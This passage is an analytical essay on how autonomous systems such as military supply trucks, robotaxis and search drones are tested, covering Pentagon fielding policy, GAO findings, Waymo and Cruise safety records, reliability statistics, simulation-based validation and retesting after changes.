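Strict limits on a system also make it less dangerous to release before testers have finished. For example, a software agent that can't access the live database can start on real repairs while people still review each one. Some officials and developers would go further and get much of their evidence from use. They would give a few units to real users, watch what happens, fix the faults and then widen the release.

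### The argument for an early release

No test range reproduces real use, because users and bystanders do things that testers don't expect. Soldiers might hang camouflage netting over the supply truck's sensors, or local people might learn that the truck stops for anyone who steps into the road. A unit in the field could discover both problems in the first week.

Delay also does harm. Suppose an army loses ten drivers a year to roadside bombs, and driverless trucks would save eight of them. Another year of testing then means eight more deaths, and is worthwhile only if it prevents at least that much harm. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND Corporation report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, makes a similar argument about self-driving cars. In most of the futures they modelled, allowing the cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver saved more lives than waiting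 until they were nearly perfect. But Kalra and Groves assumed the 10% improvement. A regulator first has to find out whether the cars are safer at all, which is much of the reason for testing them.

In wartime a system can go out of date while people are still testing it. In *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command*, Ryan quotes the commander of Ukraine's drone forces as saying that better drones sometimes appear before the military has finished buying the previous ones. American programmes move far more slowly. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reports that the Pentagon expected 79 of its major weapon programmes to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from 10 years for 82 programmes in 2019.

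A small release limits the harm while users look for faults. Suppose the supply truck has a fault that injures someone once in 10,000 hours of driving. A thousand trucks, each driving 40 hours a week, would injure four people a week, but ten trucks would injure one person about every 25 weeks. An army that starts with ten trucks could find the fault after one injury instead of dozens. The pilot would have to last longer than a month, though, because ten trucks have about an 84% chance of getting through a month without an injury, which would make the truck look safe.

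### The Pentagon's plan for autonomous weapons

Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, adopted this view as policy in a speech at the National War College in November 2025. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said, according to Military Times (2026). He would accept more failed purchases so that troops don't have to fight without equipment they need. In a memorandum that month, he ordered the department to reduce test oversight, streamline test requirements and adopt an "adaptable" approach to testing.

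Hegseth's trade makes sense if a failed purchase only wastes money. But if testers miss weak brakes on the supply truck and it reaches a unit, the soldiers around it are in danger, and the Pentagon has increased the operational risk it wanted to reduce.

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is to set up a new command for autonomous warfare by 1 October 2027. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the project's tasks include developing a procurement process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. In a letter of 19 October, the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote that the military would expand or cut systems based on competitions, exercises and combat performance. They also promised that nobody would declare the new systems ready "on paper". MeriTalk notes that the letter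 gives no date for the start of operational testing.

The leaders don't use speed to excuse poor evidence. The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role* quotes them as writing that "urgency does not excuse imprecision". They plan to use operational units as "incubators" for new systems and let commanders in Europe and the Pacific choose different mixes of them.

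Competitions, exercises and combat provide evidence of very different quality. A competition can show which of several drones does best at a task, but the winner may still be unfit for use. An exercise can be as good as an ordinary operational test if someone chooses the conditions carefully and records what the software did. Combat is the most realistic of the three, but often the hardest to learn from. When a drone doesn't come back, its operators may not know whether the enemy jammed it or shot it down, or whether its software failed. Commanders also tend to send a drone where they expect it to work, so a high success rate may partly reflect their choice of missions.

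The project is moving quickly. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that West and Strasiser set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for discussing the command's buying powers with Congress. They wrote that Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress passes no law.

### Robotaxis as a test of the idea

Robotaxi companies have the best data on staged release. Waymo first ran its cars with a person behind the wheel who could take over. It then removed that person in a small part of the Phoenix area, opened the service to the public there in 2020, and later added other cities. It also introduces new kinds of road in stages. Employees rode in driverless cars on freeways for more than a year before Waymo offered those trips to the public in November 2025.

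Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared the cars with human drivers over 56.7 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Nobody was behind the wheel on any of these miles. The researchers made the comparison as follows:

1. They counted the crashes that Waymo had to report to the federal road safety regulator, regardless of who was at fault.
2. They calculated a human crash rate for the same cities from police reports and traffic data, leaving out freeways.
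3. They adjusted the human rate to match the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.
4. They raised the human rate for injury crashes, because people don't report all of these crashes to the police.

Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or death, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo later extended the comparison to 127 million miles driven up to September 2025 and reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries.

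In 2024, the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo used a different method, counting liability claims over 25.3 million miles. They found two claims for bodily injury, where human drivers would have had about 26, and nine for property damage instead of 78. Insurance claims don't depend on police reports, and they mostly reflect crashes for which the insured car may be responsible. Waymo's staff took part in both studies, but the two methods have different weaknesses and produced similar results, which is strong evidence that the cars injure fewer people than average drivers do on the streets where they operate.

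It is weaker evidence for other claims. The average human driver includes people who are drunk or texting, so a car can beat the average and still fall short of the competent driver in the new UN rules. None of the four cities gets much snow. The mileage is also too low to compare deaths. American roads have about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so ordinary driving over Waymo's 127 million miles would have led to only one or two.

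### What use can and cannot reveal

Use can expose mistakes that crash counts miss. In late 2025 the Austin school district reported that cameras on its buses had recorded Waymo's cars illegally passing stopped school buses at least 19 times. Waymo changed its software, the district reported further violations, and in December the company announced a recall. The cars had hit no children, so comparing injuries would not have revealed the problem. The district found it because it was watching for illegal passing with its own cameras.

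But developers can't discover a rare harm through use until it first occurs. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, which is normally a sensible fallback, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's cars had already driven millions of miles without a driver, but the company had not prepared them for a person trapped underneath. Starting with a small deployment exposes fewer people to such a fault but doesn't prevent the first injury.

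The crash also showed how much evidence from use depends on honest reporting. A company whose expansion depends on its safety record has a strong reason to leave things out of that record. Cruise did not at first make the dragging clear to officials. Three weeks after the crash, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The state said this was partly because the company had misrepresented safety information.

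Near misses can give earlier warning than accidents. The supply truck's owner could record each hard stop and each time a soldier has to step in, and investigate the worst cases every week. These records are useful only for conditions the truck has encountered. Records from a peacetime summer won't show how the truck handles ice or how it responds to an enemy who jams its sensors.

An early release therefore suits some systems much better than others. Users can learn a lot at little risk from an unarmed drone that photographs open fields, since the worst likely outcome is a broken drone. A porter could walk beside the hospital cart on its first deliveries and carry the blood if the cart stops. For a weapon that chooses its own targets, the first mistake might be an attack on civilians. Slowing the release afterwards can't undo that, so most of the evidence has to come before the weapon is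 fielded.

### Whether tailored testing becomes less testing

Supporters of early fielding say they want to move tests into real use, not abandon them. GAO's reports give some reason to doubt that this is happening. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026) covers cuts to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently checks the testing of American weapons. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian positions from 126 to 30 and to end its contractor support within seven days. He expected this to save $300 million a year and make the forces more efficient. By September 2025 the number of positions had risen to 45.

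The office's list of programmes to oversee fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for several years. Even so, by a rough count, the number of programmes per civilian position rose from about two to almost four. Staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both. A halt to a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

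Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged with others or ended, and others because the office decided it no longer needed to oversee them, so the shorter list doesn't prove that the Pentagon is testing less. The office's coverage of fast-track programmes is more worrying. These programmes use the middle tier of acquisition, a route that skips some of the usual steps. In February 2026 the office's list included 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, according to Military Times, although the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand this oversight. Staff feared that the armed services could use the fast track to avoid tests that the law would otherwise require.

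The services may still have run good tests of their own on the other 95 or so efforts. GAO found an increased risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but it didn't confirm a case of this. It studied staffing and oversight, so a count of the tests that programmes had dropped would be stronger evidence. The Pentagon offered only technical comments on the report.

In December 2025, GAO recommended that testers help plan each purchase from the start, test in repeated rounds, and get feedback from users throughout. It also recommended giving testers access to digital twins, which are detailed computer models that engineers update as the real system changes. Officials from nearly half the programmes GAO examined said they had not consulted testers while planning the purchase. Air Force testers sometimes waited an extra year while officials negotiated with a contractor for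 data and models. Some of the delay that people blame on testing probably comes from involving testers too late.

The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The rejected recommendation would have required the Navy to make formal agreements for continuing user feedback, and the Navy replied that its policy already calls for working with fleet operators. The Pentagon and the Navy also complained that GAO had unfairly blamed testing for delays. GAO clarified that they have several causes, including technical problems that programmes discover late. The complaint about blaming testing weakens the case for cutting test oversight, because cutting it would save little time if testing causes little of the delay.

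Involving users earlier could give the Pentagon much of what it wants from early fielding. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends placing operators with developers early, when design changes cost less. It also recommends changing test safety rules for vehicles with no one on board, since some precautions exist to protect a crew. The supply truck's developers could invite a platoon to use an early version on a range every month, so that they learn about the camouflage netting before the truck goes to war.

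A separate problem is whether anyone will collect the evidence once an AI system is in use. In October 2026 GAO reported on a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Still, without monitoring, the Pentagon would take on the risks of fielding a system early and learn very little from its use.

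The office responsible for the Pentagon's AI guidelines is also understaffed. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that it had filled three of its ten positions by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April. The Pentagon agreed to address the staffing and to give the council that coordinates this work a formal charter. By 22 October it had done neither, and officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the posts during a reorganisation. Hegseth had argued in January that the risks of moving too slowly on military AI outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment".

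### Approval, waivers and stopping rules

Both sides accept independent approval where the law requires it. The Director must still approve operational test plans for major programmes, and Hegseth told the office to drop only functions that were redundant or that the law didn't require. They disagree about how far independent approval should extend beyond the legal requirement. The fast track falls outside the office's formal mandate, and GAO asked Congress to consider whether to explicitly require oversight of it.

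Independence matters as much for test plans as for assurance arguments, because managers may want to cut an exercise that would embarrass them. A Senate bill would create a robotics command with its own budget and authority to run operational tests. One organisation could then request a drone, pay for it and judge whether it works. This would not be entirely new, since the armed services already have their own test organisations, but it would make an outside check more valuable.

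The reorganisation may also have weakened the office's authority to refuse a plan. It removed the Director's senior deputies, who ranked roughly level with a two-star general, and gave their roles to less senior staff. It also closed the directorate for emerging technologies. The Director told GAO that he was trying to create more senior supervisory positions. GAO recommends that testers help to plan purchases, but they may become attached to them too, so someone else should approve the final test plan.

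Recorded waivers should be easier to agree on. Under MIL-STD-882, a senior official already has to accept the risk when a programme skips required safety work. A waiver for an early release could name the missing test, the untested conditions, the person who accepted the risk and the date by which the programme must run the test. Writing this down would take little time, so supporters of early fielding would have little reason to object. It would also address GAO's concern about undocumented faults, because the unit that receives the truck would know that nobody had tested it on ice.

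Stopping rules have some support on both sides, but the details are unsettled. West and Strasiser say they will cut systems that perform badly. Cutting a drone because a rival drone performed better is different from halting one because it endangers its own side, and a staged release needs a rule for halting before the release begins. For the supply truck, the rule could pause every vehicle after any injury, or after two failures within 1,000 hours to detect a person. Someone outside the project should decide when the trucks may start again, since the project team will nearly always think it has found the cause.

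## How much evidence simulated and live tests can give

Each approach to the test plan relies at some point on counting successful tests. Supporters of large-scale simulation and of early fielding rely on this most, because they expect that enough successful runs will show a system is safe. Supporters of run-time limits answer that nobody could run a whole system enough times, and this dispute is partly a matter of arithmetic.

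### Counting trials without a failure

Suppose the hospital cart has a probability *p* of failing on any one delivery, and one delivery doesn't affect the next. The chance that it completes a delivery is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it completes *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers can rule out a failure probability of *p* or worse with confidence *C* if a cart that bad would get through all *n* trials with a probability of at most 1 − *C*:

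(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the number of trials:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up

The number for a plan that tolerates one failure follows from the same reasoning, with the probability of at most one failure on the left-hand side.

| Failure probability to rule out | No failures, 95% confidence | One failure, 95% confidence | No failures, 99% confidence |
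|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 | 46,050 |

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below *p* takes about 3/*p* trials with no failures. Ruling out a failure probability ten times lower therefore takes ten times as many trials. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more.

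A confidence of 95% means that a cart exactly at the limit would pass by luck one time in 20, not that the cart has a 95% chance of being safe. A good cart can also fail the test by bad luck. A cart that fails once in 10,000 deliveries, which is ten times better than a claim of 1 in 1,000 requires, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials. A plan with 4,742 trials and one permitted failure would reject the same cart only 8% of the time, so a hospital that can run the extra trials may prefer it.

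Testers have to decide how many failures to allow before they start. If they planned 299 trials and saw one failure, they can claim only that the failure probability is below about 1.6%, not 1%. If they keep adding trials until the results look acceptable, their real confidence is lower than the figure they report.

The table also applies only if nobody changes the software during the trials, but engineers who see a failure usually fix the cause. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. They see no way to become confident in a repair except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. A strict count of trials therefore restarts from zero after each repair.

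Repeated repairs also bring smaller and smaller gains, because engineers first find the faults that show up most often. Littlewood and Strigini cite the test record of a command-and-control system as an example. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

### Drawing the trials from the intended use

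The formula works only if the trials are a random sample of what the system will do in service. Suppose the supply truck never fails by day but fails on one night trip in 20, and a fifth of its trips are at night, so it fails on one trip in 100 overall. The truck is certain to pass if a team runs all 299 test trips by day. If the team instead draws the 299 trips at random from the real schedule, it will see at least one failure about 95% of the time.

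For the same reason, tests that a planner chose for their difficulty, such as those from a boundary search, don't count towards *n*. If the truck's software always reacts the same way to the same inputs, a thousand runs of one simulated trip count as one trial.

A reliability figure therefore applies only to a particular use of a system. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system is much more reliable at some sites than at others. They knew of no way to measure how demanding an environment is, so testers could not use a result from one environment to predict reliability in another. To estimate the truck's reliability, a team has to know which routes, loads, weather and traffic the truck will encounter, and roughly how often it will encounter each.

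### Very rare failures

Three papers applied this kind of arithmetic to systems that can kill people. The target in civil aviation is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of flight. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A tester running one copy would wait more than 1.1 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years. One failure is also too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

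Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also asked whether faster testing would help. The expected test time is

*D* = *RKt* / *P*

where *R* is the time it takes to test one input, *K* is the number of inputs the system receives per hour, *t* is the length of the mission in hours and *P* is the permitted failure probability. If testing an input takes a tenth of a second, a flight controller that receives ten inputs a second needs the full 1.1 million years. A system that receives one input a day needs only 16 months. Butler and Finelli thought few real-time systems would benefit, because slower systems usually do more computing for each input and the tester also has to check whether each answer is right.

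Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They started with an observer who has no prior opinion of a program and watches it run for *t*₀ hours without a failure. The observer's probability that it will run for another *t* hours is then

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. The same holds for any length of time, so an even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires observing a billion first. A good record with similar products raises the probability of failure-free operation, but not nearly enough to make up for observation that is several orders of magnitude too short.

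*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, uses the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark for driverless cars. To show with 95% confidence that the cars' death rate is no higher, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. Waymo's 127 million driverless miles are less than half that distance. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than only showing that it is no higher than a limit, would take the same hundred cars about 400 years and 8.8 billion miles.

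The same paper shows that a claim about injuries needs far fewer test miles than one about deaths, because injuries are more common. People report about 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so by the formula, a company could show that it matches that rate with just under 4 million injury-free miles.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest level but also acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

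Computers are now much cheaper, so far more simulated testing is possible. Supporting a claim of less than one failure in a billion hours takes about 3 billion failure-free hours. If 10,000 computers each simulated flights at a hundred times normal speed, this would take about four months. Looking back at their 1993 paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted that very extensive simulated testing had become feasible. They argued that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment works properly and whether the software that marks each run as a pass or a failure can be trusted. They also rejected the idea, which some readers had taken from the 1993 paper, that one numerical limit applies to all software. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence that a team can collect about it.

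### Pairing live runs with simulated ones

An imperfect simulator can still make live tests more informative. Suppose a team wants to know how late the supply truck arrives on average. It drives 100 randomly chosen trips, simulates the same trips, and then simulates thousands of others. On the 100 paired trips, the real truck averages 3 minutes late and the simulated one 2 minutes. On the extra trips, the simulated truck averages 4 minutes late. The simplest correction adds the 1-minute difference from the paired trips, for an estimate of 5 minutes.

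Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a more general version of this correction. For *n* pairs and *k* extra simulated runs, the estimate is

average of (live result − *b* × simulated result) over the pairs + *b* × average simulated result over the extra runs

The multiplier *b* sets how much weight the simulator gets. With the best choice of *b*, the variance of the estimate, which measures its random error, is the variance from live runs alone multiplied by

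1 − *r*² × *k*/(*k* + *n*)

Here *r* is the correlation between live and simulated results. It is 1 if the live result follows from the simulated one by a simple scaling, and 0 if scaling the simulated result does not help predict the live one. When simulated runs are unlimited, the factor becomes 1 − *r*². At a correlation of 0.9, the variance falls to 19% of its value without simulation, so 100 live runs give as much precision as about 526 would alone. At 0.5, they match about 133. The number of simulated runs matters less than the correlation. With a correlation of 0.9 and 900 extra simulated runs, the 100 live runs match about 369.

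Improving the simulator therefore usually helps more than adding simulated runs. Luo and colleagues also found an easier way to raise the correlation, by training a model to predict the live result from the simulator's output and the features of the scenario. A team can't use the same pairs both to train this model and to make the estimate. Luo and colleagues tested their method on a set of recorded drives, a car simulator paired with real driving, and a four-legged robot, and in all three cases it gave less uncertain estimates than the usual method.

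Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested a related method on robots that handle objects. Researchers in this field often report a success rate from only 20 to 40 real trials. The team built a simulated copy of each real set-up, with matching objects, starting positions and lighting, and ran the same learned control software in both. They used the paired results to correct the simulator's bias and calculate a range that should contain the true average success rate. They needed 20 to 25% fewer real trials than they would have needed to get an equally narrow range without simulation, both for software trained on one task and for a large general-purpose model adapted to several.

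This saving is useful but modest. The variance formula gives about the same saving for a correlation of 0.45 to 0.5, although Badithela and colleagues calculated their ranges differently. They also report a case where the simulator differed so much from reality that it gave no advantage over real trials alone.

Both methods estimate averages, and neither helps much with rare disasters. If all 299 live trips succeed, the live result never varies, so no correlation can be calculated. Luo and colleagues state that their method doesn't cover the extreme results that matter most for safety. The team with the supply truck could use it to estimate the average delay or the margin left after braking, but not to show that the truck kills someone less than once in a million trips.

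### Correlations that don't carry over

Both methods also assume that the pairs and the extra simulated runs come from the same mix of conditions. Live tests rarely cover the same mix, because teams test where it is safe and convenient. Suppose the truck succeeds on 96% of real trips on dry roads and 98% of simulated ones, so the team subtracts two percentage points from every simulated result. A simulated success rate of 95% in snow is then corrected to 93%. But if the simulator gives the tyres far too much grip on snow, the true rate could be 65%, and the dry-road pairs would not reveal the error.

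A high correlation can also mislead within the tested conditions. Real and simulated trucks will both do well on clear days and badly in storms, so their results will be correlated over a whole year. Among the stormy days alone, however, the simulated results may not predict which real trips will fail. A team that wants to make a claim about storms needs paired real and simulated trips from storms.

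Badithela and colleagues trace the gap between simulation and reality to unrealistic lighting and surface textures, and to poor models of friction and contact. The gap matters less when comparing versions of a system. Several earlier studies they review found that simulators ranked different versions of a robot's software in much the same order as real trials did. A developer can therefore use a simulator to decide which of two detectors to keep, even if the simulator is too inaccurate to show how often the better one misses a pedestrian.

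### Accelerated searches for rare failures

Testers can also save time by simulating dangerous moments more often than they occur and then correcting for it, a technique called importance sampling. Suppose another vehicle swerves in front of the supply truck on one trip in 10,000, and the truck hits it one time in 20, which makes one such collision in 200,000 trips. A team would have to simulate about 20 million ordinary trips to see 100 of these collisions, but only about 2,000 trips if every trip included a swerve. It would then divide the collision rate in those trips by 10,000 to get the rate in ordinary use.

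In the best-known demonstration, published in *Nature* in 2023, Shuo Feng and colleagues trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres when these would be most revealing. They tested a real automated car this way on test tracks, with the other traffic simulated, and estimated that the method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

A gain of this size could make the 275 million miles manageable, but only if the correction is right. If vehicles actually swerve in front of the truck on one trip in 2,000, the true collision rate is five times the estimate. Badithela and colleagues likewise object that when importance sampling is used for self-driving cars, an error in the assumed mix of conditions biases the result. Like any simulated test, the search also misses dangers that nobody put into the model.

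### Accrediting a simulation for one use

Before a simulated result can count as evidence for approval, somebody has to show that the simulator is good enough for the purpose. The US military divides the work into three parts. Verification checks that the simulator's code does what its designers intended. Validation checks how closely its results match the real world. Accreditation is an official's decision to accept the simulator for a stated use.

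For the truck's brakes, the process could run as follows:

1. The team states the question and the tolerance. The simulator must predict the truck's stopping distance to within 2 metres, on dry or wet paved roads, at up to 20 metres per second and with any permitted load.
2. It draws speeds, loads and road surfaces at random from that range and runs live braking trials that the engineers didn't use to build the simulator.
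3. It compares each trial with the simulator's prediction. If 59 out of 59 predictions are within 2 metres, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of predictions in this range are further out.
4. It checks the largest errors for a pattern, such as stops that are always longer than predicted when the truck is fully loaded.
5. An official accredits the simulator for this question and this range only.

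The accreditation doesn't cover gravel or how well the truck's detector detects pedestrians. A simulator that models brakes realistically may still render pedestrians unrealistically.

The Department of Defense recommends that the government own the simulators it relies on, so that the developer's goals don't influence the results. Where possible, the simulators should run the exact software that will go into the vehicle. Contracts can hinder this, because a manufacturer may refuse to hand over its software or interface details. The department treats simulation as a complement to live testing, not a replacement, and lists excessive reliance on simulated results as a risk.

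The sample-size formula shows why replacing live tests with simulation would be hard to justify. Suppose a team makes 59 random trips both live and in simulation, and the truck succeeds every time in both. The team can be 95% confident that the simulator wrongly shows a success on fewer than 5% of trips. It then simulates a million more trips without a failure. The real truck could still fail on nearly 5% of trips, because the simulator could wrongly show a success on that many, so the million simulated trips add almost nothing to the 59 live ones. To claim a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 in this way, the team would need 29,956 such pairs of trips, and the live trips alone would then support the claim.

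Simulation can support a stronger claim only if engineers have reason to trust its results between the conditions they have checked against real trials. They do for brakes, because stopping distance changes smoothly with speed and load and the physics is well understood. A few dozen real trials can then justify relying on millions of simulated stops. Engineers have no comparable theory for a learned detector. The dispute over simulated tests is therefore mostly about what engineers know about a component rather than how many tests they can run.

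### Claims that can rest on volume

The more severe a failure is, the smaller *p* must be, and the harder it is to run enough trials. If the survey robot has to finish nine surveys out of ten, 29 successful surveys are enough. If the hospital wants the cart to stall on fewer than one delivery in 1,000, it needs 2,995 deliveries without a stall. At 40 a day that takes 75 days, during which a porter can walk beside the cart. Both teams can use live trials without a simulator. Nobody can run enough live trials to show that the truck will almost never kill anyone, and simulated trials depend on an accreditation that live trials can't fully support. The evidence for that claim has to come mainly from something other than a large number of trials.

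Run-time limits can make part of such a claim testable again. The truck's monitor had to prevent all but one in 10,000 of the collisions that the driving model would otherwise cause. Testers can show this with 29,956 staged emergencies, which a test bench could run in about three weeks at one a minute. The staged emergencies must resemble those the driving model gets into on the road. If the bench feeds the monitor simulated sensor readings, somebody also has to accredit those readings.

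Mathematical structure can do the same for explicit rules. *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems* (Eder, Huang and Peleska, 2021) uses the controller of a driverless freight train as an example. The train's sensors can report any position or speed, but the controller can only command it to accelerate, coast or brake. The method groups inputs that the controller should treat alike and reduces the controller to a finite set of states. It then generates a finite set of tests that every correct program passes and every faulty one fails at least once. This guarantee depends on assumptions, such as a maximum number of states in the program, which engineers can check by analysing its source code. If the assumptions hold, passing every test proves that the logic is correct, whereas random trials could only put a limit on its failure rate. The method would suit the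 hospital cart's stopping logic, but not its learned obstacle detector.

The sample-size formula doesn't include complexity. A cart with one obstacle detector and a cart with fifty interacting components both need 2,995 random deliveries to support the same claim, because the trials cover how the components affect one another. Complexity does affect whether engineers can use alternatives to running many trials. They can prove the simple cart's logic correct and check a model of its brakes in an afternoon, but they have no comparable way to confirm a model of fifty components that share data.

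Complex surroundings are a bigger obstacle because they make it hard to draw a random sample of the conditions the system will face. The hospital can list a month of deliveries and sample from the list, but an army can't list the situations a convoy will meet on roads it shares with frightened civilians and an enemy who changes tactics. Even a very large number of successful runs then supports a claim only about conditions like those in which the convoy ran.

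## Whether earlier evidence still counts after a change of mission, setting or software

An army rarely uses a system only in the conditions its testers sampled. The supply truck gets a new route, cargo or software version, and someone has to decide which old results still apply. Accepting them all is dangerous, but repeating all the tests can cost as much as the first round.

The people who used older equipment did most of the adapting when its job changed. The Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings, which crews worked out how to use against moving vehicles. An autonomous system may have no crew to adapt it, so testers will probably have to show whether the software can do the new job.

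### What each kind of change can break

A new mission changes what counts as success. Suppose the army starts using its supply truck to evacuate wounded soldiers. The truck brakes as well as before and still stops for pedestrians. But a two-hour delay that was acceptable for ammunition could kill a patient, and nobody has tested whether the truck drives smoothly enough for someone with a broken back. The change invalidates the top claim of the assurance argument and may also raise the harm class.

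New operating conditions mostly cast doubt on claims about what the system can sense and how it moves. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle designed for well-marked American roads that the army needs to use in the United Kingdom, where traffic drives on the left, or on roads with no markings. Its braking results would still apply on similar surfaces, but its lane-keeping results would not. Any reliability figure would also no longer apply, because it was based on a sample of American driving.

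New software can invalidate claims unrelated to the reason for the update. If developers retrain the truck's detector to recognise cyclists, it may get worse at recognising children. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) warns that training a model several times on the same data can produce different models. Testers should therefore treat a retrained detector as a new component even if nobody changed the data or the code. They also have to consider how a model's behaviour might change when engineers compress it to fit another computer.

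### Moving a search aircraft from the open sea to a port

Suppose a coastguard uses an uncrewed aircraft to look for people in the water. Officials approved it for daylight flights over open sea, with one operator watching from a ship. The coastguard now wants to fly it over a busy port, at first with the same software.

| Claim approved for the open sea | What the port changes | Evidence needed |
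|---|---|---|
| The aircraft can fly for six hours | Nothing, if its load and speed stay the same | The earlier endurance flights |
| The software always orders a return at the fuel reserve | The right size of the reserve, but not the logic | The earlier proof and a check of the new setting |
| The aircraft holds its height to within 5 metres | Gusts around cranes and warehouses | A few flights beside the tallest structures in strong wind |
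| It knows its position to within 10 metres | Steel structures that reflect satellite signals | A few flights past surveyed points |
| The operator never loses contact | Cranes that block the signal and radio traffic from ships | A few flights at the edges of the search area |
| The detector finds a person in the water | Wakes, buoys, rubbish and small boats | New image tests and live searches |
| The aircraft keeps clear of obstacles | Cranes, masts and helicopters | New simulations and flights |
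| If it fails, it comes down without hurting anyone | People and boats underneath | A new fallback and tests of it |
| One operator can check every alert | Many more objects that could trigger an alert | New trials with operators |

A few confirming flights are enough only when the team has a good reason to expect the old result to hold. For height, engineers could use the sea trials to model how the aircraft responds to gusts, and might then predict that it will stray by at most 4 metres beside a crane. If it strays by 7 metres, the model is wrong for the port and the claim needs a full set of new tests. The team should set the limit before the flights, or it may be tempted to explain away a bad result.

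The detector needs new evidence because its record at sea is less relevant than it looks. Suppose the aircraft made 1,000 test searches at sea for a dummy in the water and found it every time. By the sample-size formula, the team can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 0.3% of people in similar searches. But if only ten of the searches took place among several boats, the other 990 provide very little evidence about how it would perform in a crowded harbour. With the same confidence, those ten rule out only a miss rate above about 26%.

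Some evidence will remain true but no longer be strong enough. If testers showed that the engine fails less than once in 1,000 hours, that figure still holds in the port. That failure rate may have been acceptable over empty water, where the coastguard would lose only the aircraft, but not over a ferry terminal. The team could look for better evidence about the engine or keep the aircraft away from the terminal.

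The fallback is the sensible place to start, because the rest of the work is wasted if the aircraft has nowhere safe to come down. The coastguard might then limit flights to the outer harbour, which has fewer boats and no cranes.

A detector retrained on pictures of the port might find more people among boats but fewer in open water, so the earlier sea results would no longer count as evidence, even for use at sea. A coastguard that wants one aircraft for both places has to repeat the sea tests, or keep two versions of the detector and make sure that nobody loads the wrong one.

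### The Pentagon's rules for changed systems

The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires testers to check that changes made after the initial operational test haven't degraded critical safety features. They should use automated tools, including simulation, whenever feasible. The tests must also identify any new operating states. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can then require extra tests tailored to each new or revised state. A change in how the system moves between states may require new operational tests of the whole system.

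The Department of Defense excludes unarmed platforms from the directive, so the rule would apply to the search aircraft only if someone armed it. Suppose the aircraft has five states: transit, search, tracking, return and landing. Each state could lead to any of the other four, which gives 20 possible transitions. Adding a sixth state, such as attack, raises the number to 30. Almost any new state changes the transitions too, because a state is of little use if the system can't enter it. Whether the team has to retest the whole aircraft therefore depends on the Director's judgement.

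The rule works well for software with explicit states but less well for a retrained detector. A new detector can leave every state and transition unchanged and still cause the aircraft to start tracking at the wrong moment. The general requirement to check safety features covers this case, but following the more specific rules about states would not reveal the problem.

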